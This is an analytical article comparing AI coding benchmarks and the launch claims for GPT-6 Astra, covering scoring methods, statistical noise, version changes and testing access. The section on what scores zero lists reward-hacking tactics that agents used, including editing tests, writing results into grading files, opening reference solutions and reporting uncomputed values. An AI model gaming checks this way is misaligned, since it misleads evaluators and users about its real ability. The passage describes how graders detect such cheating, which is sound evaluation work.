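Akita's test is better at finding models that can't do the job at all. Scores on version 2 run from 27 to 96, and the worst applications had faults that any user would notice. Akita himself uses the ranking to rule out the models in the bottom two tiers, then chooses among the best by speed, cost, harness and the subscriptions he already pays for.

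### SvelteBench

SvelteBench needs no human judgement once someone has written the tests. Khromov built it for Svelte, a framework for the interactive parts of web pages. Svelte 5 introduced syntax called runes, one of which marks a value so that the page updates whenever the value changes. Khromov explains in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY* (2025) that most models struggled with Svelte 5 because their training data contained few examples of it.

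A general benchmark could easily miss this weakness. All of SWE-bench's tasks are in Python, so a model can do well on them even if it can't use runes. Qwen 3.7 Max showed a similar gap in Akita's test, where it misused RubyLLM. Developers who depend on a less common tool have good reason to write their own tests, because nobody else may be testing how well models use it.

SvelteBench copies the method of HumanEval, an early benchmark in which models write short functions and automatic tests check them. According to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*, the program prompts a model to write a series of Svelte components, the building blocks of a page, and runs prepared tests on each one. One component is a counter that starts at zero and has buttons to raise and lower it.

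The Svelte project now publishes results from version 2.0 on its own site. In a January 2026 run, the small model GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 91% by passing 20 of 22 tests, but it completed only seven of the nine components, or 78% (Svelte, 2026). The second figure matters more to a developer who needs whole components that work. The run cost about 3 cents, so repeating it to measure the noise would be easy, whereas repeating one of Akita's runs can cost more than $40.

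The model's instructions in that run included the tests that each component had to pass, and it could use a service that the Svelte project runs for AI agents. In an older SvelteBench run, the model had a summary of Svelte's documentation that explained the runes. Scores from runs with this kind of help measure whether a model can follow current documentation, while scores from runs without it measure what the model already knew. Both are useful to a developer, but the two aren't comparable.

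SvelteBench is also close to saturation for the best models. In December 2026, 39 of its 286 entries scored 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached that score a year earlier, when davis9001's *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench* (2025) recommended the model to other Svelte developers. The writer recalled that the previous favourite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored over 99%. The post also mentions known faults in one of the nine tests, so even a perfect score on that test may not mean that the code is correct. Svelte developers could still learn from the results that both models handled the new syntax, and then choose between them on price.

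### Games without a score

In *Vibecode Benchmarks*, Rašić asks models to write five kinds of game: Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a real-time strategy game, a Minecraft clone and a flight simulator with First World War dogfights. He leaves the grading to visitors, who can play each finished game in a web browser and read its code.

Each kind of game has one fixed prompt of a few sentences. The strategy game, for example, must let the player build, gather resources and explore the map, with "simple but nice-looking graphics". The model decides everything else. These prompts are more like the short requests Lee found in real use than the long descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro.

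The page lists the harness for most of the recent entries, and often the effort setting, time and cost. Claude Opus 5 wrote the strategy game, the Minecraft clone and the flight simulator in three hours for $64. GPT-6.1 Terra wrote its versions in ten minutes for 48 cents. Anyone can play both sets and decide whether Opus's games are worth more than 130 times as much. That judgment depends on what the player wants from the games, so a table of scores can't replace it.

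Because Rašić doesn't give scores, he also has no rubric to defend and no ranking that a one-point error could change. When the models improved, he could move to harder games without making old results misleading. All his 2025 entries use Minesweeper, but in 2026 he used it only for two small models that people can run at home.

But the collection doesn't show how reliable a model is, because each model usually gets one attempt at each game. Rašić's rule is to use the prompt without any follow-up, but he made two exceptions. He reported a bug to Claude Sonnet 5, which then fixed it, and he corrected syntax errors himself in a game by the small model Gemma 4-12B. He notes both exceptions beside the games, but a visitor who missed the notes would think the models had done better than they did.

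Visitors also learn little about a game's code by playing it. They will notice if a plane flies through a mountain, but not that the program would be hard to change. As on Chatbot Arena, attractive presentation can sway people, although here they can at least check whether the game works. A developer choosing a model for long-term work would have to review the source code, which is the part that takes Akita so much time.

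## Artificial Analysis and the launch of GPT-6 Astra

The first round of version 2 of Akita's benchmark cost about $390 for 29 models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $3,013.30 running a single model through its general test suite, according to its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. It can afford this because it sells services to other companies, including some of the AI labs whose models it ranks.

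### From side project to testing firm

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, two former consultants, began Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023. In a podcast interview, they said Hill-Smith had been building a legal research assistant and couldn't find neutral figures on which models were good, fast and cheap enough for it. They put their own comparisons online in early 2024. Artificial Analysis now has offices in San Francisco and Melbourne and has tested more than 500 models. It also tests the services that host them and the chips they run on.

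The firm's best-known product is its Intelligence Index, an average of tests in areas such as office work, science, coding and general knowledge. In May 2026 the firm added the Coding Agent Index, which covers only programming.

### How the Coding Agent Index works

The Coding Agent Index is the average of three tests with equal weight, and each agent attempts every task three times. Artificial Analysis uses 322 tasks in the current version, 2.1:

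| Test | Tasks | What the agent does | Value of one task in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes the code of an open-source project | 0.25 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes a job at the command line | 0.51 points |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers a question about a project's code | 0.27 points |

FrontierCode-AA uses Cognition's tasks and checks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge of code quality.

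Terminal-Bench, which the Laude Institute maintains, covers software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration. Its tasks include "live-database-cutover", "freecad-impeller" and "uefi-bootkit". Terminal-Bench supplies a fifth of the tasks but a third of the score, so each of its tasks counts about twice as much as one from either of the other tests.

In the third test, from Scale AI, the agent has to trace how a program works and explain it rather than write code. Questions have ten or eleven grading criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them. GPT-6 Luna votes five times on whether the answer meets each criterion. The agent fails if it changes the project's files while looking for the answer.

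Each row of the leaderboard is a combination of model, harness and settings, so a model tested at two effort settings gets two rows. The leaderboard therefore compares Claude models in Claude Code with GPT models in Codex. Artificial Analysis also runs the same two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in many harnesses to isolate the effect of the harness.

### What counts as zero

An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, runs out of time or stops because of a safety refusal. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security holes, which models and the companies serving them often refuse to do. Artificial Analysis retries an attempt up to ten times if the company's safety system blocks it, but the score remains zero if the model itself refuses and stops.

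Some agents instead hand a refused task to another model. Artificial Analysis scores the finished work as usual, so a row named after one model may include work by another. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* charts how often this happens when the substitutes are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Customers get the same substitution, so the score describes the product fairly, though it describes the model less exactly.

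Reward hacking also leads to a zero. On Terminal-Bench, ordinary tests first decide whether an attempt passed. Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, then reads the full record of every passing attempt, along with the task, its tests and the reference solution. It fails the attempt if the agent:

- edited the tests or wrote its own result into the grading file
- opened the reference solution supplied with the task
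- got the solution or the expected output from somewhere else, such as a website or a downloaded dataset
- reported a value that it had never computed

An agent may use the internet, for example to install packages or read a library's documentation before writing its own solution. It may even search for the answer, as long as it finds nothing and then solves the task itself. The judge is instructed to consider what the agent obtained, not where it connected. This rule is more precise than blocking the network, which would make many realistic tasks impossible, but it depends on a language model's ability to distinguish research from copying. The methodology gives no error rate for the judge. Because the judge reviews only passing attempts, its mistakes can wrongly lower a score or leave an inflated one in place, but they can't restore credit for a good solution that the tests rejected.

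Terminal-Bench 4.1 repaired some of those tests and made cheating harder by running the agent's program as an untrusted user in a separate process during grading. Artificial Analysis had saved the agents' earlier work, so it could apply the new tests without paying for new runs. It kept the old score where the new tests couldn't grade the saved work.

### OpenAI's case for Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, among other fields, and "the best model for software engineering to date". Two days later, the announcement had these coding results, in percent except for the last column:

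| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Database migration (OpenAI's own test) | Coding Agent Index 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 74.1 | 64.5 | 53.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 50.9 | 57.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 53.4 | – | 68.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 53.5 | 50.3 | 67.2 |
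| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 43.6 | – | 61.2 |

Astra leads in only three of the table's six columns, and one of those is a private OpenAI test. Its lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench is one or two of the 66 tasks, and its lead over Gemini on DeepSWE is less than one task. But Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model on Terminal-Bench. That 21-point gain is more than three times its standard error, under the assumptions used for Real-SWE.

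For FrontierCode, OpenAI added a message telling Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says that it didn't optimise the message for the test and that Codex users get something similar. That makes the result a fair test of Astra in Codex, but the table doesn't list such a message for the other models. Even with the message, Astra finished a fraction of a point behind Fable 5.

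The scores are also the highest each model reached at any effort setting. Astra's best results on two tests may come from different settings, in which case a user would have to switch settings to get both.

### The outside result

Artificial Analysis published its own results on launch day in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra scored 67 on the Coding Agent Index, about level with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70. OpenAI's table leaves Fable 5.1's score blank and omits Muse Spark 1.3.

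OpenAI probably didn't leave the blank to hide Fable 5.1, since the same announcement shows Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on the Intelligence Index and Astra at 61.2. Timing is a likelier reason. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google had all announced updates to their leading models that week. Still, the table was missing the result on the index that most clearly went against the claim "the best model for software engineering", which Artificial Analysis had published two days earlier.

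The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. The index then used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE 1.0, while OpenAI reported newer versions of both. The index also included questions about code, for which OpenAI listed no separate score. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 trails Astra by 2 points on Terminal-Bench and 7 on DeepSWE. With the same gaps in the index, Fable 5.1 would have needed an 18-point lead on the code questions to lead by 3 overall. So either Fable 5.1 was much better at answering questions about code, or the older test versions and different harnesses produced different gaps.

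### Are three points meaningful?

Artificial Analysis gives no margin of error for the index in its methodology, but the number of tasks allows an estimate. For an average of three tests,

SE = ⅓ √( SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² )

where SE₁, SE₂ and SE₃ are the standard errors of the separate scores. The September version had 89, 113 and 124 tasks. If a model scores about 67% on each and always gets the same outcome when it repeats a task, the separate errors are 5.0, 4.4 and 4.2 points, and the index has an error of 2.6 points. The difference between two models has the same error if their scores correlate at 0.5. Two equally good models would then end up at least 3 points apart about one time in four.

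Fable 5.1's lead is therefore weak evidence that it was the better model. Another reason for caution is that GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 3 points higher on the same index at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). Perhaps too much reasoning hurts this model, as it at first seemed to hurt GPT-5 on SWE-rebench. But if the difference was due to chance, the 3-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra could be too.

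Epoch AI provides a second check. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that Astra scored highest on Epoch AI's general index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. On the software engineering part, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. This supports the order that Artificial Analysis found, but Epoch AI also collects results from other people's benchmarks, so the two indexes may share some tests.

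OpenAI could reasonably say that Astra was level with the best coding models, but neither its own table nor the outside results supported calling Astra the best. Artificial Analysis also exaggerated when it wrote that Astra made "significant gains" on the Coding Agent Index, because Astra's 2-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller than the estimated standard error.

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index. The index mostly measures skills other than coding, so the tie is weak evidence on the coding claim. Astra gained 6 points on a set of difficult academic questions and lost ground on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. The tie matters more for OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's most intelligent model. In OpenAI's own table, Astra ranked behind three Anthropic models on that index, although it came first on Epoch AI's. Which model ranks first depends on how much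 weight each index gives to areas such as mathematics, where Astra is especially strong.

### Fewer tokens at a higher price

The efficiency result was much clearer than the ranking. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, so the two cost about the same per task. Astra matched Fable 5's score at less than half the cost.

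A saving of two thirds is far too large to be due to chance, and it was more useful than the 2-point gain to someone choosing a coding tool. The saving didn't carry over to other work. On the Intelligence Index, Astra used only about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol, and each task cost 75% more. A company using Sol for both programming and office work therefore had a reason to switch only its programmers to Astra.

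The advantage also didn't last long. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.1 Sol at its second-highest effort setting had scored one point more than Astra on the coding index for less than 15% of the cost. The scores were practically equal, so most developers who had moved to Astra for its efficiency had a reason to switch to Sol.

### GPT-6.2 in November

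On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that the company also claimed that Astra wrote cleaner code and that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at a fifth of the cost.

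The same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index, and that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Both new models scored higher than their predecessors on the Intelligence Index, Astra by 5 points and Sol by 2.

Sol's index fell by 3 points because its score on the questions about code fell by 14. That fall alone would have lowered the index by almost 5 points, so Sol must have gained about 5 points in total on the other two tests, although a gain that small may be luck. The 14-point fall is unlikely to be luck because it is about three times its standard error. There is therefore good evidence that Sol became worse at explaining code, but no evidence that it became worse at writing it.

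Artificial Analysis found that the new Sol was more likely to leave out key facts. This may be a side effect of using fewer tokens, since shorter answers have less room for details. The grading penalizes such omissions heavily because, as with FrontierCode's blocking checks, failing one criterion fails the whole question. If a model's chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria falls from 95% to 92.5%, its pass rate drops by 14 points, from 60% to 46%.

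OpenAI's claim about FrontierCode can still be true, but it compares Sol with Astra rather than with the previous Sol, so it doesn't show that Sol improved. A developer who mostly wants finished code could ignore the drop, but one who uses the agent to understand an unfamiliar project should care about it. The index can't distinguish between these uses, so Artificial Analysis advises looking at the separate scores as well.

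Astra's score was unchanged, but OpenAI had cut the price of input and output tokens by 20% and the price of repeated input by 60%.

### Eight versions in seven months

By November, the Coding Agent Index was on its eighth version:

| Version | In use (2026) | Coding tasks | Terminal-Bench | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May–June | SWE-Bench Pro (hard version) | 2.0 | Credit by rubric |
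| 1.1 | June–July | DeepSWE 1.0 | 2.0 | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | July | DeepSWE 1.0 | 2.0 | Must meet every criterion |
| 1.3 | July–August | DeepSWE 1.0 | 2.0 | Pass rule refined |
| 1.4 | August–September | DeepSWE 1.0 | 2.1, with zeros for reward hacking | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | September–October | DeepSWE 1.1 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
| 2.0 | October–November | FrontierCode 1.1 | 4.0 | GPT-6 Luna as judge, some criteria reworded |
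| 2.1 | Since November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 4.1 | Unchanged |

There were good reasons for most of these changes. Agents had been copying the published fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, and the leading models' scores on DeepSWE had bunched together. The later versions of Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE also fixed faulty grading.

Every part of the index has changed since May. The coding test has changed four times and Terminal-Bench three times. The questions about code still come from the same Scale AI set, but their grading has changed four times.

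Changes to the index can greatly affect scores. On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 80 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). In September the same model had 65. Most of the fall probably came from the new rule that ended partial credit on questions about code. If Sol's scores on the other two tests had stayed the same, its score on these questions would have dropped by about 45 points. That is plausible, because an answer that meets nine out of ten criteria now fails. Astra's 67 put it slightly ahead of Sol in September, but a reader who compared it with Sol's 80 from July would have thought that OpenAI's new model was much worse.

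The order of the models also changed. In late July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) advertised that Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on the index at less than half the cost. By early September, OpenAI's own table put Fable 5 2 points ahead of Sol. That gap is within the noise, so the models may have been equal all along. If so, the July claim was useful mainly for its cost comparison.

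Costs are also hard to compare across versions of the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task in July and $1.99 in late September, even though OpenAI had lowered its prices in between. Artificial Analysis had moved the index from version 4.1 to 4.3.2, and the new set of tasks evidently required more work.

The frequent changes have drawn criticism. Artificial Analysis answers in its methodology that its methods may change, but that public comparisons are meant to be like for like within one version. That is enough for a developer choosing among current models, but not for measuring how much agents improved between May and November, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

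The firm's other answer is its Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* describes as a single scale for models released years apart. It relies on item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model Stanford's AIMS Lab used on DeepSWE. The method uses the results of models that have taken both an old and a new test to work out how much harder the new one is, and then puts all scores on one scale. This works only if enough models have taken both tests and the tests measure roughly the same ability. The Progress Index covers language models in general, so it doesn't make scores from different versions of the coding index comparable. Artificial Analysis could help with that by running a few old agents on each new version and publishing their scores under both the old and new versions.

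### Accounts, customers and investors

A lab that knows who is testing its model could give the tester a better version than customers get. Meta showed this risk when it promoted a Chatbot Arena ranking for a variant of Llama 4 Maverick that the public couldn't download. The founders of Artificial Analysis say they guard against this with "mystery shopper" accounts, which they register under addresses that don't belong to the firm. They run the tests as ordinary customers and can then compare the results with those they get through access provided by the lab.

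Anonymous testing can't protect a score published on launch day if the public can't use the model yet. On 3 September OpenAI offered Astra only to a limited set of organisations, so an anonymous customer couldn't have signed up. The score of 67 almost certainly came through access that OpenAI knew about. For GPT-5.6, Artificial Analysis said publicly that it had supported OpenAI with pre-release evaluation. An anonymous rerun a week or two later would show whether customers got the same model, and publishing the result beside the launch-day score would let readers compare the two.

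AI labs also pay the firm for private testing, and other companies buy its reports. The founders say that nobody pays to appear on the public leaderboards, but the firm still has a reason not to upset labs that are its customers. Its treatment of OpenAI is somewhat reassuring. Artificial Analysis had worked with OpenAI before the GPT-5.6 launch, yet in September it placed Astra behind Fable 5.1, and in November it reported "No improvement in Coding Agent Index" for a release that OpenAI was promoting as better at coding. The judge that recorded Sol's 14-point drop was also an OpenAI model, so favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain that result.

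Some of Artificial Analysis's named investors have connections to the companies it tests. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross both went to work on AI at Meta in 2025, and Adam D'Angelo has sat on OpenAI's board. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The day before Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis published a post headlined "Muse Spark 1.3: Meta reaches the frontier". There is no sign that investors influenced the post, and Astra's results put it level with Muse Spark 1.3 on coding. The company page names the investors, but a note in the post about Meta would serve readers better.

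Cognition has a more direct interest in the coding index, since it wrote the FrontierCode tasks and sells its own agent and model. It also hosts the models that its Devin tool runs on in Artificial Analysis's comparison of harnesses. Outsiders can check all of the index except Cognition's private tasks. Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, and Artificial Analysis has published its version of the questions about code along with the judge's settings. These two parts make up 190 of the 322 tasks and two thirds of the score.

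## How soon outside results appear

Artificial Analysis published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI announced the model. Other testers have published results anywhere from a few hours to six weeks after a release, and they have no access to some models.

### From launch day to six weeks later

Several testers date their results, so the delay can be measured. SWE-rebench (2026) logs the dates when it added models, and Rašić puts a date beside each game. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, which Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives as the release date. The official SWE-bench board is harder to date. Willison, who calls it "infrequently updated", reported its new run on 19 February 2026, so the results were out by then.

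| Tester | Model | Released | First result | Access | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026 | Same day | From Anthropic before release | $3.76 per task (general index) |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | Same day | Almost certainly from OpenAI | $3,013 (general index) |
| Aider | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Same day | Public | $36.83 |
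| Rašić | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Same day | Paid ChatGPT plan | Not given |
| AkitaOnRails | Claude Sonnet 5 | End of June 2026 | 1 July (a day or so) | Public | $25.83 (later rerun) |
| SWE-rebench | MiniMax M2.5 | 12 Feb 2026 | 13 Feb (1 day) | Public | About $22 |
| Rašić | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | 5 Sept (2 days) | Codex | Not given |
| SWE-rebench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 13 Feb (8 days) | Public | About $320 |
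| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | By 19 Feb (up to 14 days) | Public | Not given |
| SWE-rebench | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 20 March (15 days) | Public | About $180 |
| SWE-rebench | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 March (43 days) | Public, after a wait | About $110 |

The SWE-rebench costs are the published price per problem multiplied by the number of tasks and by five, the number of attempts at each task. The cost for Opus 4.6 is based on the prices and tasks of the February set, which came after the model's first result.

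Rašić's results for GPT-5.3-Codex appeared with no delay, while SWE-rebench's took 43 days. Since both tested the same model, the difference came from how they work and what access they needed.

### What holds results up

Cost doesn't explain the order in the table, since the most expensive tests appear first. The founders of Artificial Analysis recalled in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that they spent hundreds of dollars on all their benchmarking when the firm began. By early 2026, running a single model through the general index cost $547 for GLM-5, $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Co-founder George Cameron said the firm spends more than its published figures because it repeats its tests but publishes the cost of a single run.

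The coding index is expensive too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a cost of $7.09 per task for Astra, or about $2,100 for one pass through the roughly 300 tasks. The firm makes three passes. A company with paying customers can afford that on launch day. For developers who work alone, the price mostly limits how often they repeat a run, not how soon they start.

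The runs are also short. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three games for Rašić in 141 minutes, for $39. AkitaOnRails recorded times from 6 minutes to just over two and a half hours on version 2 of Akita's test. Checking takes longer, because Akita reads the code and the logs and has to restart any run he throws out for copying.

Much of the delay at SWE-rebench comes from its schedule for adding models. On the same day, it added MiniMax M2.5, released one day earlier, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eight days earlier. It added its next batch of models 35 days later, so a model released at a random time in between would have waited about two and a half weeks on average. The Nebius team added models on five dates in November and December 2025 but on only four in the first four months of 2026. SWE-rebench later moved to larger batches of tasks, according to AI-RADAR, and this may make developers wait even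 longer.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing interface

Most benchmarks also need an API, which lets a program send requests to the model. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as "the most capable agentic coding model to date". Paying ChatGPT users could try it in Codex that day, but API access was "rolling out soon", according to a post of the same title on OpenAI's forum.

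Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model at scale, because of the security risk that its coding skills could also help attackers. Running a benchmark also requires automating a model at scale. SWE-rebench needed 240 runs per model for its January tasks, whereas Rašić needed a single session in Codex.

Willison guessed that GPT-5.3-Codex might be missing from the SWE-bench run because it had no API. He was very likely right, because SWE-rebench also left it out of its results in the same weeks and said it would add the model "once API access becomes available".

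When SWE-rebench added GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 March, the model scored 58.2%, and 58.6% at its highest effort. GPT-5.2, an older and more general model, scored 64.4% at medium effort. This is a reason to doubt that the newer model was much better, but it doesn't show that it was worse, because with 57 tasks a gap of 6 points is only about one standard error. By then, GPT-5.4 had been out for 15 days, and few developers were still deciding whether to adopt GPT-5.3-Codex.

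OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025 and opened API access to it on 23 September, according to OpenAI's *Codex 升級全新登場* (2025). SWE-rebench added the model on 9 October, 24 days after its release. The wait for API access accounted for eight of those days.

### Who gets early access, and on what terms

The only sure way to publish results on launch day is to test the model beforehand, and the lab decides who can. Anthropic let Artificial Analysis test Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in advance. It also gives a small group of customers access a few days before a launch, according to its *Behind the model launch* (2026). OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, Axios reported. Plus subscribers got it in Codex a day later, according to Notebookcheck. Rašić's games came only one day after Plus subscribers got access.

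These periods are short compared with what some safety testers get. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A few days is enough to run a coding benchmark but leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

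On the voting site Arena, formerly LMArena, a lab can keep an unwelcome score from being published if the model is unreleased, but not if it is public. Arena's written terms, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a company test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, receive the results privately and withdraw the model at any time. Once Arena starts testing a public model, neither side can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test is finished.

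Arena's terms are stricter for a score on launch day. The company has to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, make that model public within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. Otherwise, Arena removes the score. Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Meta's special version of Llama 4 Maverick would have broken these rules. Companies can still try several variants in private and release the best one, the practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised.

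Artificial Analysis is less open about its terms. In its Fable 5.1 announcement, the firm disclosed that it did a "pre-release evaluation" for Anthropic, but not whether Anthropic saw the results first or could have asked for a delay. It could answer both questions by adding a sentence to each launch-day post. After launch, the firm can test through anonymous accounts, which leaves a lab no practical way to hold back a result.

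### Models that outsiders can test only in part

Some models never reach the public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so the seven coding tests in this comparison couldn't include it at launch. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, was also closed to independent testers, but they could test Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable's scores are therefore the best outside evidence on Mythos 5, except on tasks that trigger the safeguards.

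Those safeguards also caused problems. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that filters checked each request for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. In Claude Code, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the only sign was a separate log entry. Through the API, the model refused flagged requests unless the tester had switched on the same fallback.

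The effect varied by test. Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th. The worst case was ProgramBench, a coding test in which models write whole programs from scratch. Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100% there, so its score would have been at least partly a score for Opus 4.8.

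Anthropic also required all Fable 5 users to let the company keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. Nearly three months after the launch, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result on the foundation's newest test. Anyone with private coding tasks faces the same choice between getting an early score and keeping the tasks secret.

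Anthropic then withdrew the model for a time, which meant that outsiders couldn't repeat their tests until it came back.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro at 62 and at 88

A score published soon after release shapes opinion even if it is wrong, and the error can come from something other than the model. Meta blamed faulty hosting for Maverick's poor early results but did not show that hosting was the cause. Akita's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are much stronger evidence that problems outside the model can cause poor results.

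Akita first ran the model in the OpenCode harness through the reseller OpenRouter. Gemini's service attaches a coded signature to the model's reasoning, and the harness has to send that signature back with the next request. Runs kept failing partway through with the error "Corrupted thought signature", and the model scored 62. Akita then ran it in Google's own harness, Antigravity, which connects to Google directly, and it scored 88.

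In AkitaOnRails' guide to the scores, 62 means he doesn't recommend a model for programming, and 88 means it is suitable with closer review. In the July table, Gemini ranked joint 16th of 31 models with 88 and would have ranked 28th with 62.

Akita blames the connection for the low score. The error message supports him, but he changed the route and the harness at the same time, and Grok 4.3 had gained 37 points from a change of harness alone. As a partial check in August, AkitaOnRails ran Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode again, this time with a direct connection to Google. The error never appeared, and the model scored 93. So OpenCode wasn't the obstacle for Gemini models in general, and the route probably explains most of the 26 points. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode with a direct connection would show how much. That test would probably be cheap, since the run with 3.7 Flash cost $4.12 and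 took 43 minutes.

Reading the log and trying another route helped, but waiting a few weeks wouldn't have. SWE-rebench had added Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 March, and the fault was still there when Akita ran version 2 of his test in July. The same broken connection could also lower a model's score on the Coding Agent Index, which counts errors as zero, but not on DeepSWE, which excludes errors in the provider's service.

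DeepSeek V4 Pro had a similar start. AkitaOnRails first listed it as "unmeasurable" in OpenCode, then gave it 89 on version 1 after connecting it to Claude Code through a small adapter. In the same update he withdrew several accusations. He had marked models down for inventing functions, but then he checked the library's source code instead of relying on memory and found that some of their code was correct. His verdict that Claude Sonnet 5 had failed stood for 29 days.

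### When the test changes a week later

An early score can also mislead when everything works, if the test has become too easy. Artificial Analysis revised both of its indexes in the week after Astra's launch, and its new results of 9 September looked very different:

| Index | Model | 3 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 62 |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 62 |
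| Coding | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 55 |
| General | GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| General | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

In six days Astra caught up with Fable 5.1 on both indexes, and its coding lead over Sol grew from 2 points to 7. The 7-point lead is more than twice its standard error under the assumptions used for the launch-day scores, so it is probably real.

Most of Astra's new lead over Sol came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%. The older version of the test had left little room for higher scores, since Fable 5.1 had already reached 91.4% on it in the general index. The launch-day figures were accurate, but they came from that older version, which could hardly have shown the improvement. Someone who read them on 3 September and didn't check later results would have underestimated Astra.

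### Testing again after launch

Even an accurate launch-day score can go out of date, because companies change models after release. OpenAI said it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. Anthropic can adjust Fable's filters at any time, which would change the share of requests that reach a weaker model.

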